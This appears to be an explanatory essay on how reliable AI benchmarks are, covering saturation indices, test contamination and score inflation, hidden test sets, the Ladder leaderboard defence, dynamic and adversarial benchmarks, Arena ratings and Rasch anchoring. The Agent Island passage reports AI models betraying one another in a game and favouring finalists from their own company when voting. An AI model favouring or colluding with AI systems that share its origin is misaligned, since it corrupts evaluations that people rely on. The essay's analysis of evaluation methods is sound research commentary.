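The "high saturation" label can also cover benchmarks whose leading models differ significantly. With 198 items, it applies even when the first and fifth models are 2.2 ordinary standard errors apart, a significant difference by a conventional test. With 10,000 items, it applies even when the gap is almost six standard errors. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still tell their leading models apart.

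The study defines a saturated benchmark as one with scores near its ceiling, but its index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model always counts as having reached it. The index therefore can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, whose questions change regularly, has an index of 0.99, one of the highest in the study, because its top five models are within 1.1 points of each other, yet they score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like stagnation. The top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, are similarly close but score 98.2% to 99.2%, and the index is slightly lower, at 0.92.

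### Do age, size and authorship matter?

According to the study's abstract, saturation becomes more common with age. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. These differences were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few benchmarks. If the three age groups had about 20 benchmarks each, the standard error of the 11.6-point difference in saturation rates would be about 16 points.

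Age probably still makes a difference, and this design might understate its effect. The study included only benchmarks with recent scores, so it would have left out old, saturated tests that evaluators had abandoned. A new test that is much too hard can also have a high index because every model fails it, which makes young benchmarks look more saturated. A better design would follow each benchmark from its release and record when the leading models became indistinguishable. Akhtar and colleagues recommend this kind of work.

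Larger tests had lower saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues name size and age as the two most consistent predictors. But part of the size result is built into the formula. In the worked example, changing the number of items lowered the index from 0.86 to 0.34, even though neither model's score changed. The standard error formula shows that more items improve resolution, but the study isn't independent evidence of this. A fairer test would repeat the analysis without size in the index and check whether larger benchmarks still had wider gaps between models.

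The same caution applies to the study's combined statistical model, which uses age, size, authorship and other properties to predict the index and explains about 88% of its variation. One of the predictors is also used to calculate the index. In addition, with many properties and only 60 benchmarks, a model can fit the existing data closely without being able to forecast how long the next benchmark will last.

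The finding on authorship is more interesting because designers could act on it. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than those written by crowds of paid or volunteer contributors, and Akhtar and colleagues say this held at comparable ages. They name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, as expert tests that stayed unsaturated despite long use. However, the crowdsourced tests were older on average, by much more than chance would explain. Experts also tend to write harder questions, so difficulty may explain the advantage better than authorship does, and a large, hard test might last just as long whoever wrote it.

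Differences in age also make other comparisons harder to interpret. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 32.9 months on average compared with 48.9. Benchmarks with known faults were more saturated than the others, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9, and people have had longer to look for faults in older tests. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests were similar in age and about equally saturated. Private test sets showed no clear advantage over public ones, a comparison covered in the next section.

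The data also contain at least one error. A sample row lists GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions, but it has 198. With the scores in that row (87.7% for the first model and 82.9% for the fifth), the correct size would raise the index from 0.80 to 0.88. Both values count as high, so this error changes little, but the index is calculated from test size, so any error in the size directly affects it.

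### When saturation is good news

People build benchmarks partly in the hope that models will eventually solve them. If the items are correct, represent the task well and haven't been memorised, then models that score near 100% can all do the task. In that case the benchmark can no longer rank them because they differ little in how well they do the task, and someone who needs it done can choose the cheapest model.

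Near-perfect scores can hide differences between models when a test lacks resolution, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows by how much. The benchmark, developed at Google, has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The best five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, and for every family they succeeded at least once in four tries. When a model had to succeed consistently across a family to get credit, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

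The stricter rule widened the range of scores from 2 points to 12 without any new questions. Much of this is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent attempts gets all four right only 89% of the time. Errors add up in the same way for someone who uses a model repeatedly, so the wider gaps are relevant to anyone who needs reliable work. The stricter score is noisier because there are only 136 families, but the 12-point difference has a standard error of roughly 4 points, small enough to separate the best of the five models from the worst.

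Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets one of GSM8K's school-level problems wrong. The problem is accidentally a kind of trick question, and people get it wrong too. Epoch AI suggests in its newsletter that such slips matter little in practice, because models may catch them during a longer task. That is plausible if the model can check its work, but less so if its first answer goes straight to a user.

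A saturated test may also be a good measure of something narrower than people assume. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that used features made for OpenAI's models. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the benchmark's organisers replied that this did not prove general intelligence, because the test's closed, predictable puzzle worlds leave out the complexity of the real one. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

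If a benchmark is valid, a regulator can still use it after every leading model passes it to check whether a model has reached a certain level, but not to measure how far the model has gone beyond that level. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber capabilities. If the test is sound, that score is strong evidence that the model can do everything the test asks for, but it puts no upper limit on what else the model can do, because a more capable successor would also score 100%.

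## Does hiding the test questions keep scores meaningful?

Evaluators hide questions mainly to prevent score inflation. This works well against direct copying but less well when developers learn from the scores, and it can't stop models from improving until they solve the whole test.

### How scores become inflated

The simplest cause is contamination, which can happen unintentionally because developers collect much of their training data from the web, where people post benchmark questions in code repositories, papers and forums. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, a study published by the research group EleutherAI, measured the effect by deliberately contaminating training data. The researchers trained language models from scratch on web text mixed with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and found that performance rose with both the size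 of the model and the number of copies of the test in the data.

The study also measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a piece of text. Larger models and more training data reduce loss, but the curves researchers fit to this trend level off at a floor, called the irreducible error. A single copy of the test in the training data pushed loss below the floor for clean data, which no increase in scale could have done according to those curves.

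The effect of having test questions in the training data varies. Further training on fresh text weakened it, as did making the model's choice of words more random. Extra training on MATH's separate practice problems raised test performance in some cases and lowered it in others, depending on how contaminated the model already was. Long solutions were exponentially harder to memorise than short ones. An evaluator who finds test questions in the training data therefore knows that a score may be inflated, but not by how much. Multiple-choice tests are probably more exposed than tests that require a page of working, since the model only has to remember a letter.

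Developers can delete test questions from their training data, often finding them by searching for long runs of matching words. This search misses questions that have been reworded or translated. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on the originals.

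A developer can also train a model on thousands of new problems in the style of the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and they don't regard it as cheating. It can make scores less valid, because a model may have become good at one format without becoming better at the wider skill that people take the test to measure. It doesn't strictly inflate scores, since the model will also do better on new questions of the same kind. Hiding the questions does little to prevent such training, because developers usually know what kind of question to expect. For example, Artificial Analysis keeps the tasks of AA-Briefcase private but publishes an example dataset that shows what they look like.

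Developers can inflate a score without seeing the questions. If a developer tests many versions of a model, keeps the one with the highest score and builds the next round of versions from it, part of each gain is luck with those particular questions. That luck adds up over the rounds.

### Measuring inflation with a matched new set

Because inflation would vanish on new questions, an evaluator can measure it by writing new questions that match the public ones, testing a model on both sets and subtracting one score from the other. To correct for any difference in difficulty, she can use a reference model that developers trained before the public test came out, and which therefore can't have seen it:

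inflation ≈ (public score − new score) for the suspect model − (public score − new score) for the reference model

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a new set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from AI. The set matched GSM8K, the benchmark of school-level word problems, in the number of steps per problem, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K (an early draft of the paper gave 13), while the best models of the time showed little sign of inflated scores. For a model that scores about 80% on both sets, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a drop of 8 points but could easily explain a drop of 2.

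Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did the same for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They call a matched set written after the fact a "retro-holdout", and their new set had to pass four checks:

- Three older models, which could not have learned from TruthfulQA, had to find the two sets about equally hard.
- A small language model trained to tell the sets apart had to do no better than chance, and it was right 53.7% of the time.
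- People who saw two public questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They managed it 31.3% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%.
- A numerical comparison of the questions' meanings had to show no significant difference between the sets.

The group then tested 20 models. The largest gap between the public and new scores was 16 points. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

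These gaps are probably mostly real, but the checks leave more room for error than they seem to. Passing a check means only that the researchers failed to find a difference. In the difficulty check, the older models' scores on the two sets differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points, but the uncertainty was 7 to 8 points for two of the three models, so a new set several points harder could have passed. The older models were also much weaker than GPT-4, as Haimes and colleagues acknowledge, and two sets that are equally hard for a weak model may not be equally hard for a strong one.

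Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers will "game" evaluations unless someone oversees them, but the gaps can't establish this because accidental copies of the questions on the web would produce them too. The link between the gaps and memorisation is also unclear. The paper compares its results with an earlier study in which models had to reproduce a missing wrong answer word for word. Mistral 7B did this most often and GPT-3.5 least often, the reverse of their order by score inflation. Three models are far too few to settle this, but the comparison is another sign that evidence of copying is a poor guide to the size of the inflation.

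GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA looked heavily inflated, whereas GSM1k showed little inflation in the best models' GSM8K scores. The form of the answers may explain the difference. For TruthfulQA, Haimes and colleagues had models choose from a numbered list, while GSM8K requires several steps of arithmetic, and EleutherAI's experiments suggest that short answers are much easier to memorise. The checks on the TruthfulQA set may also have missed a difference in difficulty.

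Some public tests can't have a matched set. Part of TruthfulQA was written by discarding every question that a certain version of GPT-3 answered correctly. That model is no longer available to repeat the filtering, so Haimes and colleagues had to leave that part out. Matched sets also age. Parts of the new TruthfulQA set were online from January 2024, and the group stands by its results only for models whose training data ends before then. The 2024 measurements therefore show that inflation can be large, but not how large it is for current models. More recent evidence is less direct, such as OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 used memorised details to solve SWE-bench Verified tasks.

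### What each reported score gives away

If questions are secret from the start, nobody can copy them from the web, but they may still leak through the servers of the companies whose models are tested. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges this risk for its semi-private puzzles. Some tests hide only the answers. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, keeps the solutions on its official grading server. This protects against accidental copying of answers, but a determined developer could pay physicists to solve the problems.

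Every score an evaluator reports also reveals something about the hidden questions. How much this matters depends on whether developers choose their models before or after seeing earlier scores.

Suppose the developers fix all k models in advance, and the hidden test has n questions. For any one model, the probability that its score is wrong by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that at least one of the k models is wrong by more than t is at most k times as large. If an evaluator wants this probability to be no more than δ, she can solve for t:

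t = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

The error is therefore of order √((log k)/n), which grows slowly with the number of models, k. With n = 1,000 questions and δ at 5%, the guaranteed margin is 4.3 points for one model and 6.7 points for the worst of 200.

The guarantee fails when developers use earlier scores to design later models. Suppose a developer learns only whether each submission scored above or below 50%, and chooses the next model accordingly. There are two possible paths after one submission, four after two, and 2^k after k. The evaluator has to guard against every model the developer might have reached. The worst-case error depends on the logarithm of the number of possible models, which is proportional to k, so the error is of order √(k/n).

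A simple attack shows the difference. Suppose the hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits many sheets of random answers. Most sheets score a little above or below 50%. If he keeps the best sheet, he gains a few points by luck. He can also take all the sheets that scored above 50% and answer each question the way most of them did. Each of these sheets has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives approximate scores on the hidden test. In every case, he would still score about 50% on new questions, because he would be guessing.

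| Random sheets submitted | Score of the best single sheet | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 55% |
| 200 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a defence in which the leaderboard announces a new best score only if a submission beats the old one by at least a fixed step. It rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the developer learns only that there is no new record. In the example, if the step is 5 points and the record starts at 50%, a random answer sheet will set a new record less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the attacker would learn almost nothing from his first 200 submissions.

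The same reasoning gives a general guarantee. The record can rise only a limited number of times before it reaches 100%, so the number of paths that a developer can follow grows much more slowly. With a well-chosen step, the error in the best announced score is at most of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's bound is worse than the bound for fixed models, but it again depends on k, the number of submissions, only through a logarithm. On a test with 1,000 questions, going from 200 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 7 but the Ladder's bound by only 1.1.

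The Ladder makes scores less precise because it hides any improvement smaller than the step. It also gives no useful score to a model that falls short of the record, although a customer may want to know how good the second-best or the cheapest model is. Public rankings that give every model an exact score are more informative but less protected. The Ladder also doesn't protect against copied questions, because its guarantee assumes that developers learn about the test only through the leaderboard.

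The danger is smaller in ordinary use than in the worst case. Developers try to build models that work rather than combine random guesses, and someone who sees a hidden test's results only a few times a year can't learn much from them. Still, the formula suggests that small hidden tests wear out faster. FrontierCode 2.0, a private programming test, has 132 tasks, while AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, has 3,000 questions. For the same number of submissions, √(k/n) is almost five times as large for FrontierCode.

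### Do rankings survive when levels do not?

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same public test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To see how much repeated tuning had distorted the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new images and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

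Each point a model gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If years of tuning had caused the fall, the newest models should instead have lost part of their lead, because part of it would have been luck with the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. To support this, they built other versions of the new set from images whose labels more people agreed on. One version reduced the average fall to about 3 points, and another removed it. An 11-point drop on a carefully matched set can therefore occur with little or no inflation in the old scores, which is a reason for caution about the drops on TruthfulQA as well.

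Moritz Hardt, the co-inventor of the Ladder, has recently argued from results like these that rankings often carry over to new data even when scores do not. He makes the argument in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. Reliable rankings would help explain that progress, because a researcher can use them to tell which of two methods is better without knowing the exact level of either.

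This argument is strongest when every model has had similar exposure to the test. Most of the ImageNet classifiers trained on the same images, so a fault in the data affected them similarly. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so their models' scores can be inflated by very different amounts. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's score was inflated by 4.6 points more than Mistral 7B's. If GPT-3.5 had led by 4 points on the public questions, it would have been slightly behind on the new ones. On GSM1k, scores also dropped much more for some families of models than for others.

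Uneven practice can also distort rankings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training on problems similar to the test before scoring it. Before this training, newer models were well ahead of older ones that had used a similar amount of computing. Afterwards, most of that lead disappeared. This method ranks models more fairly, but outsiders often can't use it on closed models because they can't train them.

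A 15-point lead on an old public test probably reflects a real difference, while a 3-point lead could be entirely due to one model having had more exposure to the questions. Leading models are often separated by less than 3 points, so rankings are least trustworthy for comparing them, which is what people most want to use rankings for.

### Two findings about private tests

A study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues seems to show that hiding questions makes no difference to saturation, which the study measures by how close the leading models' scores are. It found no statistically meaningful difference in saturation between the 52 public benchmarks and the 8 private ones. Private test data also had no reliable association with saturation in a statistical model that accounted for age, size and other benchmark properties. Akhtar and colleagues say that this rejects the hypothesis that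 public benchmarks saturate faster, and they advise designers not to rely on private test sets alone.

That advice is reasonable, but eight private benchmarks are too few to justify "rejects". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated. If only one private benchmark had been among them, along with 28 public ones, the rates would have been 12.5% and 54%, a large advantage for private tests. Even then, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small groups, would have given a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing average index values, as the study does, uses more of the information, but an average of eight is still very imprecise, so the result is compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

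Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether hiding questions prevents inflation. If five leading models have all memorised the same questions, their scores may be inflated by similar amounts and remain just as far apart. A hidden test that has never leaked will still saturate once models can solve its problems. For example, most of FrontierMath's problems were private, but its hardest tier lasted only 14 months.

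An apparently conflicting finding comes from Artificial Analysis, which released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 28 October 2026. Private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the index, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was 3 points behind the best closed model under the previous version and 12 points behind under version 5. IT之家 takes the wider gap as a sign that the new version removed gains that came from optimising for public questions.

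The 60% figure agrees with Artificial Analysis's own pages. *AI Model Evaluations* labels four of the nine tests in the index as private, and their weights in the methodology add up to 50%. CritPt v2 isn't labelled private, but when Artificial Analysis (2026) described an earlier revision in September, it counted CritPt's hidden solutions as held-out data. Adding CritPt v2's weight of 10% brings the total to 60%.

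| Test | What it tests | Weight | Hidden? | Change from version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes | None |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall | 15% | Yes | Updated |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes | New |
| CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | Answers only | Replaced CritPt, with only the harder problems |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in business software | 5% | Yes | None |
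| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | No | New |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | No | None |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert academic questions | 10% | No | Replaced Humanity's Last Exam |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No | Weight halved |

The gap's growth is harder to confirm. IT之家 attributes the figures of 3 and 12 points to Artificial Analysis. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 in early September, the best closed models scored 53 and the best open models scored 44, a gap of 9 points. New models had presumably closed most of that gap by late October.

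The 12-point gap depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open. It scored 46, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, but its developer had not yet released it for download. The best model already available for download scored 32, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* now lists Kimi K3.1 Pro among the leading open models, so 12 points is now the more relevant gap.

Version 5 of the index changed much more than the share of private material. Half of its weight is on tests that are new or replaced earlier ones, and half of that weight is on public tests. Private material rose from 45% to 60% of the index, an increase that corresponds to one test, FrontierCode 2.0.

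The scores on individual tests don't follow a simple public-private pattern either. The two tests with the most striking gaps, according to IT之家, are both public. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The test has a weight of 10%, so this gap accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the best closed model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which is private, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (28%) beat the closed Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%).

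Some evidence does support the privacy explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, as one would expect if its developer had worked towards public tests, though the model may simply be good at that kind of task. The wide gap on Terminal-Bench-Science is also weaker evidence against the privacy explanation than it seems, because a new public test can work like a hidden one until developers have had time to train on it. HLE-Diamond is harder to explain this way, because it is a revised selection from a benchmark released in January 2025.

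An earlier revision of the index shows that changing the tasks can widen the gap between models without any new secret questions. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 and the open model Kimi K2.6 a 54. In June, after a revision that increased the weight of agentic tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them 55 and 43. The gap had doubled from 6 points to 12, although none of the tests that the revision added or upgraded is labelled private. Open models may be relatively weak at long tasks with software tools, or the older tests may have been too easy to show the difference.

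The two findings are compatible. Hiding questions may have reduced inflation in the index, but the version 5 results can't separate that effect from the effect of changing the tasks. The ICML study had too few private tests to detect even a large effect on saturation, and it did not measure inflation.

A cleaner experiment would start with one pool of questions, split it at random and publish only one half. The two halves would then differ in difficulty only by chance, so a gap in scores that widened from one generation of models to the next would be good evidence of inflation. Haimes and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which benchmark makers withhold part of their data, regularly compare scores on the public and private parts, and use the comparison to decide when to retire the benchmark. The hidden half would have to be large. With 500 questions in each half and scores around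 80%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is 5 points, so an evaluator could miss inflation large enough to change the ranking of the leading models.

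## What is gained and lost by changing the questions?

A hidden test still ages because its questions may leak, developers learn a little from every reported score, and models may eventually solve all of it. Evaluators can change the questions instead, which gives models less to memorise but makes scores harder to compare from year to year. The main methods are to collect questions newer than the models, generate variants of old ones, write questions that current models fail, and have models compete with each other.

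### New questions with dates

LiveCodeBench takes programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each problem appeared. An evaluator can then test a model using only problems published after the model's training data ends. LiveBench applies the same idea to mathematics, news and other subjects.

Fresh questions are scarce, which makes the scores less precise. Suppose the contest sites supply 25 suitable problems a month and the newest model's training data ended two months ago. Only 50 problems are certain to be new to it, so if it solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Six months later there would be 200 such problems and the standard error would be 3.5 points, but by then the developer may have replaced the model.

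New problems may also be harder or easier than old ones. If a model solves 60% of the spring problems and 50% of the autumn problems, it may have memorised some of the spring ones, or the autumn contests may have been harder. Differences in difficulty matter little when several models answer the same batch, since a hard batch is hard for all of them, but in a chart of progress over several years they look like changes in the models.

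Dating the questions also doesn't prevent saturation. Contests for human programmers probably stay about equally hard from year to year, while models keep improving. Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench from its Intelligence Index in January 2026 and no longer reports it. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the change as part of a wider pattern in which the best models score almost perfectly on tests meant to challenge them. LiveBench's designers add harder kinds of tasks as well as newer questions, and the benchmark still had current scores when Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 2026.

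### Variants of one problem

In 2024, researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of GSM8K's word problems into templates. A program could then change the names and numbers in each problem without changing the reasoning it required. The researchers generated 50 versions of each problem and found that a model's score could vary noticeably from one version of the test to another, and that models did worse when the numbers changed.

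That is useful evidence about reliability, but the 5,000 generated problems come from 100 templates. If a model scores 80%, treating the problems as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points, while treating each template as one problem gives a standard error of up to 4 points. Variants can also differ in difficulty. With larger numbers, for example, a model may use the right method and still get the arithmetic wrong.

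Google DeepMind used variants to measure reliability in Humanity's First Exam, which it announced on 24 November 2026, according to the Italian site LSDI (2026). Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes text and image prompts that cover 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit only if it succeeds consistently across a family of four related prompts.

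A model that has memorised the answer to one version will probably fail another, so requiring success on all four gives some protection against memorisation. The protection is weaker if all four are public, because a model can then memorise them all. Google is trying to keep the test current through a public competition, open until 15 December, for everyday questions that today's models still get wrong.

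A deeper weakness of variants is that a model can learn the template itself if its developer trains it on similar problems. The same can happen with any test that has a recognisable format. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The ARC Prize team credited better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic, unlike the developers of earlier models, could see the format before it finished the model.

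The article compares this result with results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a more unusual way.

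Ning thinks this fits a model trained on data from the genre, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. His evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from one small private test that outsiders can't check. Still, comparing a familiar format with a less familiar one is the right way to look for this problem, because more ARC-AGI-3 games in the same style would not reveal it.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

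Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, kept tests difficult by having people write questions to fool a live model. Questions that succeeded could go into the next round of the test, and once researchers had trained a better model, people tried to fool that one.

Humanity's Last Exam used a similar filter more recently. Its designers wanted it to be the last broad academic benchmark with fixed answers, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Experts sent in questions, and the organisers automatically rejected any that existing models answered correctly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that more than 70,000 attempted submissions produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Specialists reviewed these, and 2,500 made the final set.

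Keeping only the questions that certain models fail makes a test hard, but it is unfair to those models. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each answers 60 of 100 candidate questions correctly. If the organisers keep only the 40 questions that A failed, and B answered 15 of those correctly, A scores 0% and B scores 37.5%. A might gain a few points on a second attempt, because its answers vary, but it would still look much worse than B.

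The same effect exaggerates progress. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the five models tested, with 8.3%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4%. Newer models are clearly better, but they would have scored somewhat higher even if they weren't, because the organisers had not used them to reject questions. The effect is probably smaller than in the example, since the organisers used several models and kept only questions that all of them got wrong.

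Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong keys. Almost all of those 2,100 questions would get through the filter and make up about 16% of the 13,000 that remained. A test built this way therefore needs more careful human review than an ordinary one. Google's competition for Humanity's First Exam will face the same problem, although mistakes should be easier to spot in everyday questions than in research-level ones.

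### Contests between models

Arena, where visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers to their own question, needs no answer key. It also handles differences in difficulty well, because both models always answer the same question. Its researchers convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the usual scale, the probability that A beats B is

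1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 20 points means about 53%. It would take roughly 1,160 direct votes between two models to distinguish a 20-point lead from a tie at the 95% level. Votes against other models help too, since beating a model that usually beats B is indirect evidence that A is better than B.

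Arena was still running in July 2026, with separate rankings for text, code and agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Claude Fable 5 led all three. OpenAI's best model was tenth for text, but its GPT-5.5 came second on two of the eight indices that Artificial Analysis published for coding, agents and particular industries. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Arena measures what visitors prefer, and a company's rank there also depends on how many versions its competitors have entered.

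Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer, friendlier or better formatted, and they often can't check whether it is correct. In 2024 Arena's operators introduced "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and adjusts the ratings to compensate. This makes it harder to raise a model's rating with headings and bullet points, but it can penalise answers that are long because they are more complete. Developers can also choose which versions of a model to enter, and adjusting for style doesn't correct for that.

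Models can also compete without human judges. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game inspired by the television show *Survivor*. Seven randomly chosen models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, make a pitch to the group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a player who betrays too many others may reach the final and lose.

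Each model has a skill, λ, and its chance of winning a game is its own skill divided by the total skill of the seven players. This extends Arena's method to more than two players. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players were equally skilled. Its estimated skill was 5.64, and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10.

The game has no maximum score, since a better player can always beat the current leader, although Murphy notes that it could still saturate if models stop improving at it. Models also can't memorise an answer, because their opponents adapt. But each game produces only one winner, so estimating skill takes many games. Even after 152 games, the 95% range for GPT-5.5's skill ran from 3.73 to 7.97.

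When the two finalists came from different companies, the voting models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support the finalist from their own company. For OpenAI's models, the effect was 15.7 points. Murphy acknowledges that this bias undermines the scoring, which assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. But it probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead, because only about one player in five came from OpenAI, so a typical final would have about one OpenAI voter out of five.

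It is also unclear what else a good result predicts. A winning model was good at persuading other models in a low-stakes game, and that skill may have little to do with how it would negotiate a contract. Murphy has published the game logs, so outsiders can recompute the ranking. He plans to release the software that runs the games after peer review.

### Comparing scores from different tests

Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 63 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026 and at 51 in September. The 12-point fall came from two revisions of the index in between.

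Evaluators can put such scores on one scale with anchors, the questions or models that both versions share. The simplest way to do the calculation is with the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It resembles Arena's rating formula, but the opponent is a question instead of another model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Making a test harder divides every model's odds by the same number.

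Suppose model A has taken an old test and a new one, and model B has taken only the new one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all questions within a test are equally difficult.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80% (odds of 4) | 50% (odds of 1) |
| **Model B** | Not tested | 70% (odds of 2.33) |

System A scored 30 points lower on the new test than on the old one. Adding 30 points to system B's 70% on the new test would give it 100% on the old one, which is implausible. A's odds of answering correctly were four times as high on the old test, so under the Rasch model B's should be too. That gives B odds of 9.33 on the old test, or a score of about 90%.

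Now suppose A had seen some of the old questions during training and would have scored 70% without that help. Its true odds on the old test were then 2.33, so the old test was only 2.33 times as easy as the new one. B's odds become 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, a score of about 84%. The earlier estimate of B's score was 6 points too high, although B had never seen the old test.

The comparison between A and B is sound because both took the new test, but the inflated anchor distorts comparisons with models that took only the old one. For example, if model C has an uninflated score of 87% on the old test, it is ahead of B, whose true score is 84%. The inflated anchor would raise B's score to 90% and wrongly place it ahead of C.

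An evaluator could reduce this risk by using several anchor models. With one anchor and 200 questions in each test, chance error alone would give B a 95% range of about 85% to 94%. More anchors would narrow the range. But if all the anchors had seen the old questions, their average would be just as misleading, and the narrower range would make it look more trustworthy.

The calculation also assumes that both tests separate good models from weak ones equally sharply. If the new test did so twice as sharply, B's lead over A on the new test would correspond to a smaller lead on the old one, and B's estimate would be about 86% even without inflation. An evaluator can't detect this with a single anchor. She needs at least two anchors of different ability, so that she can compare the gap between them on each test.

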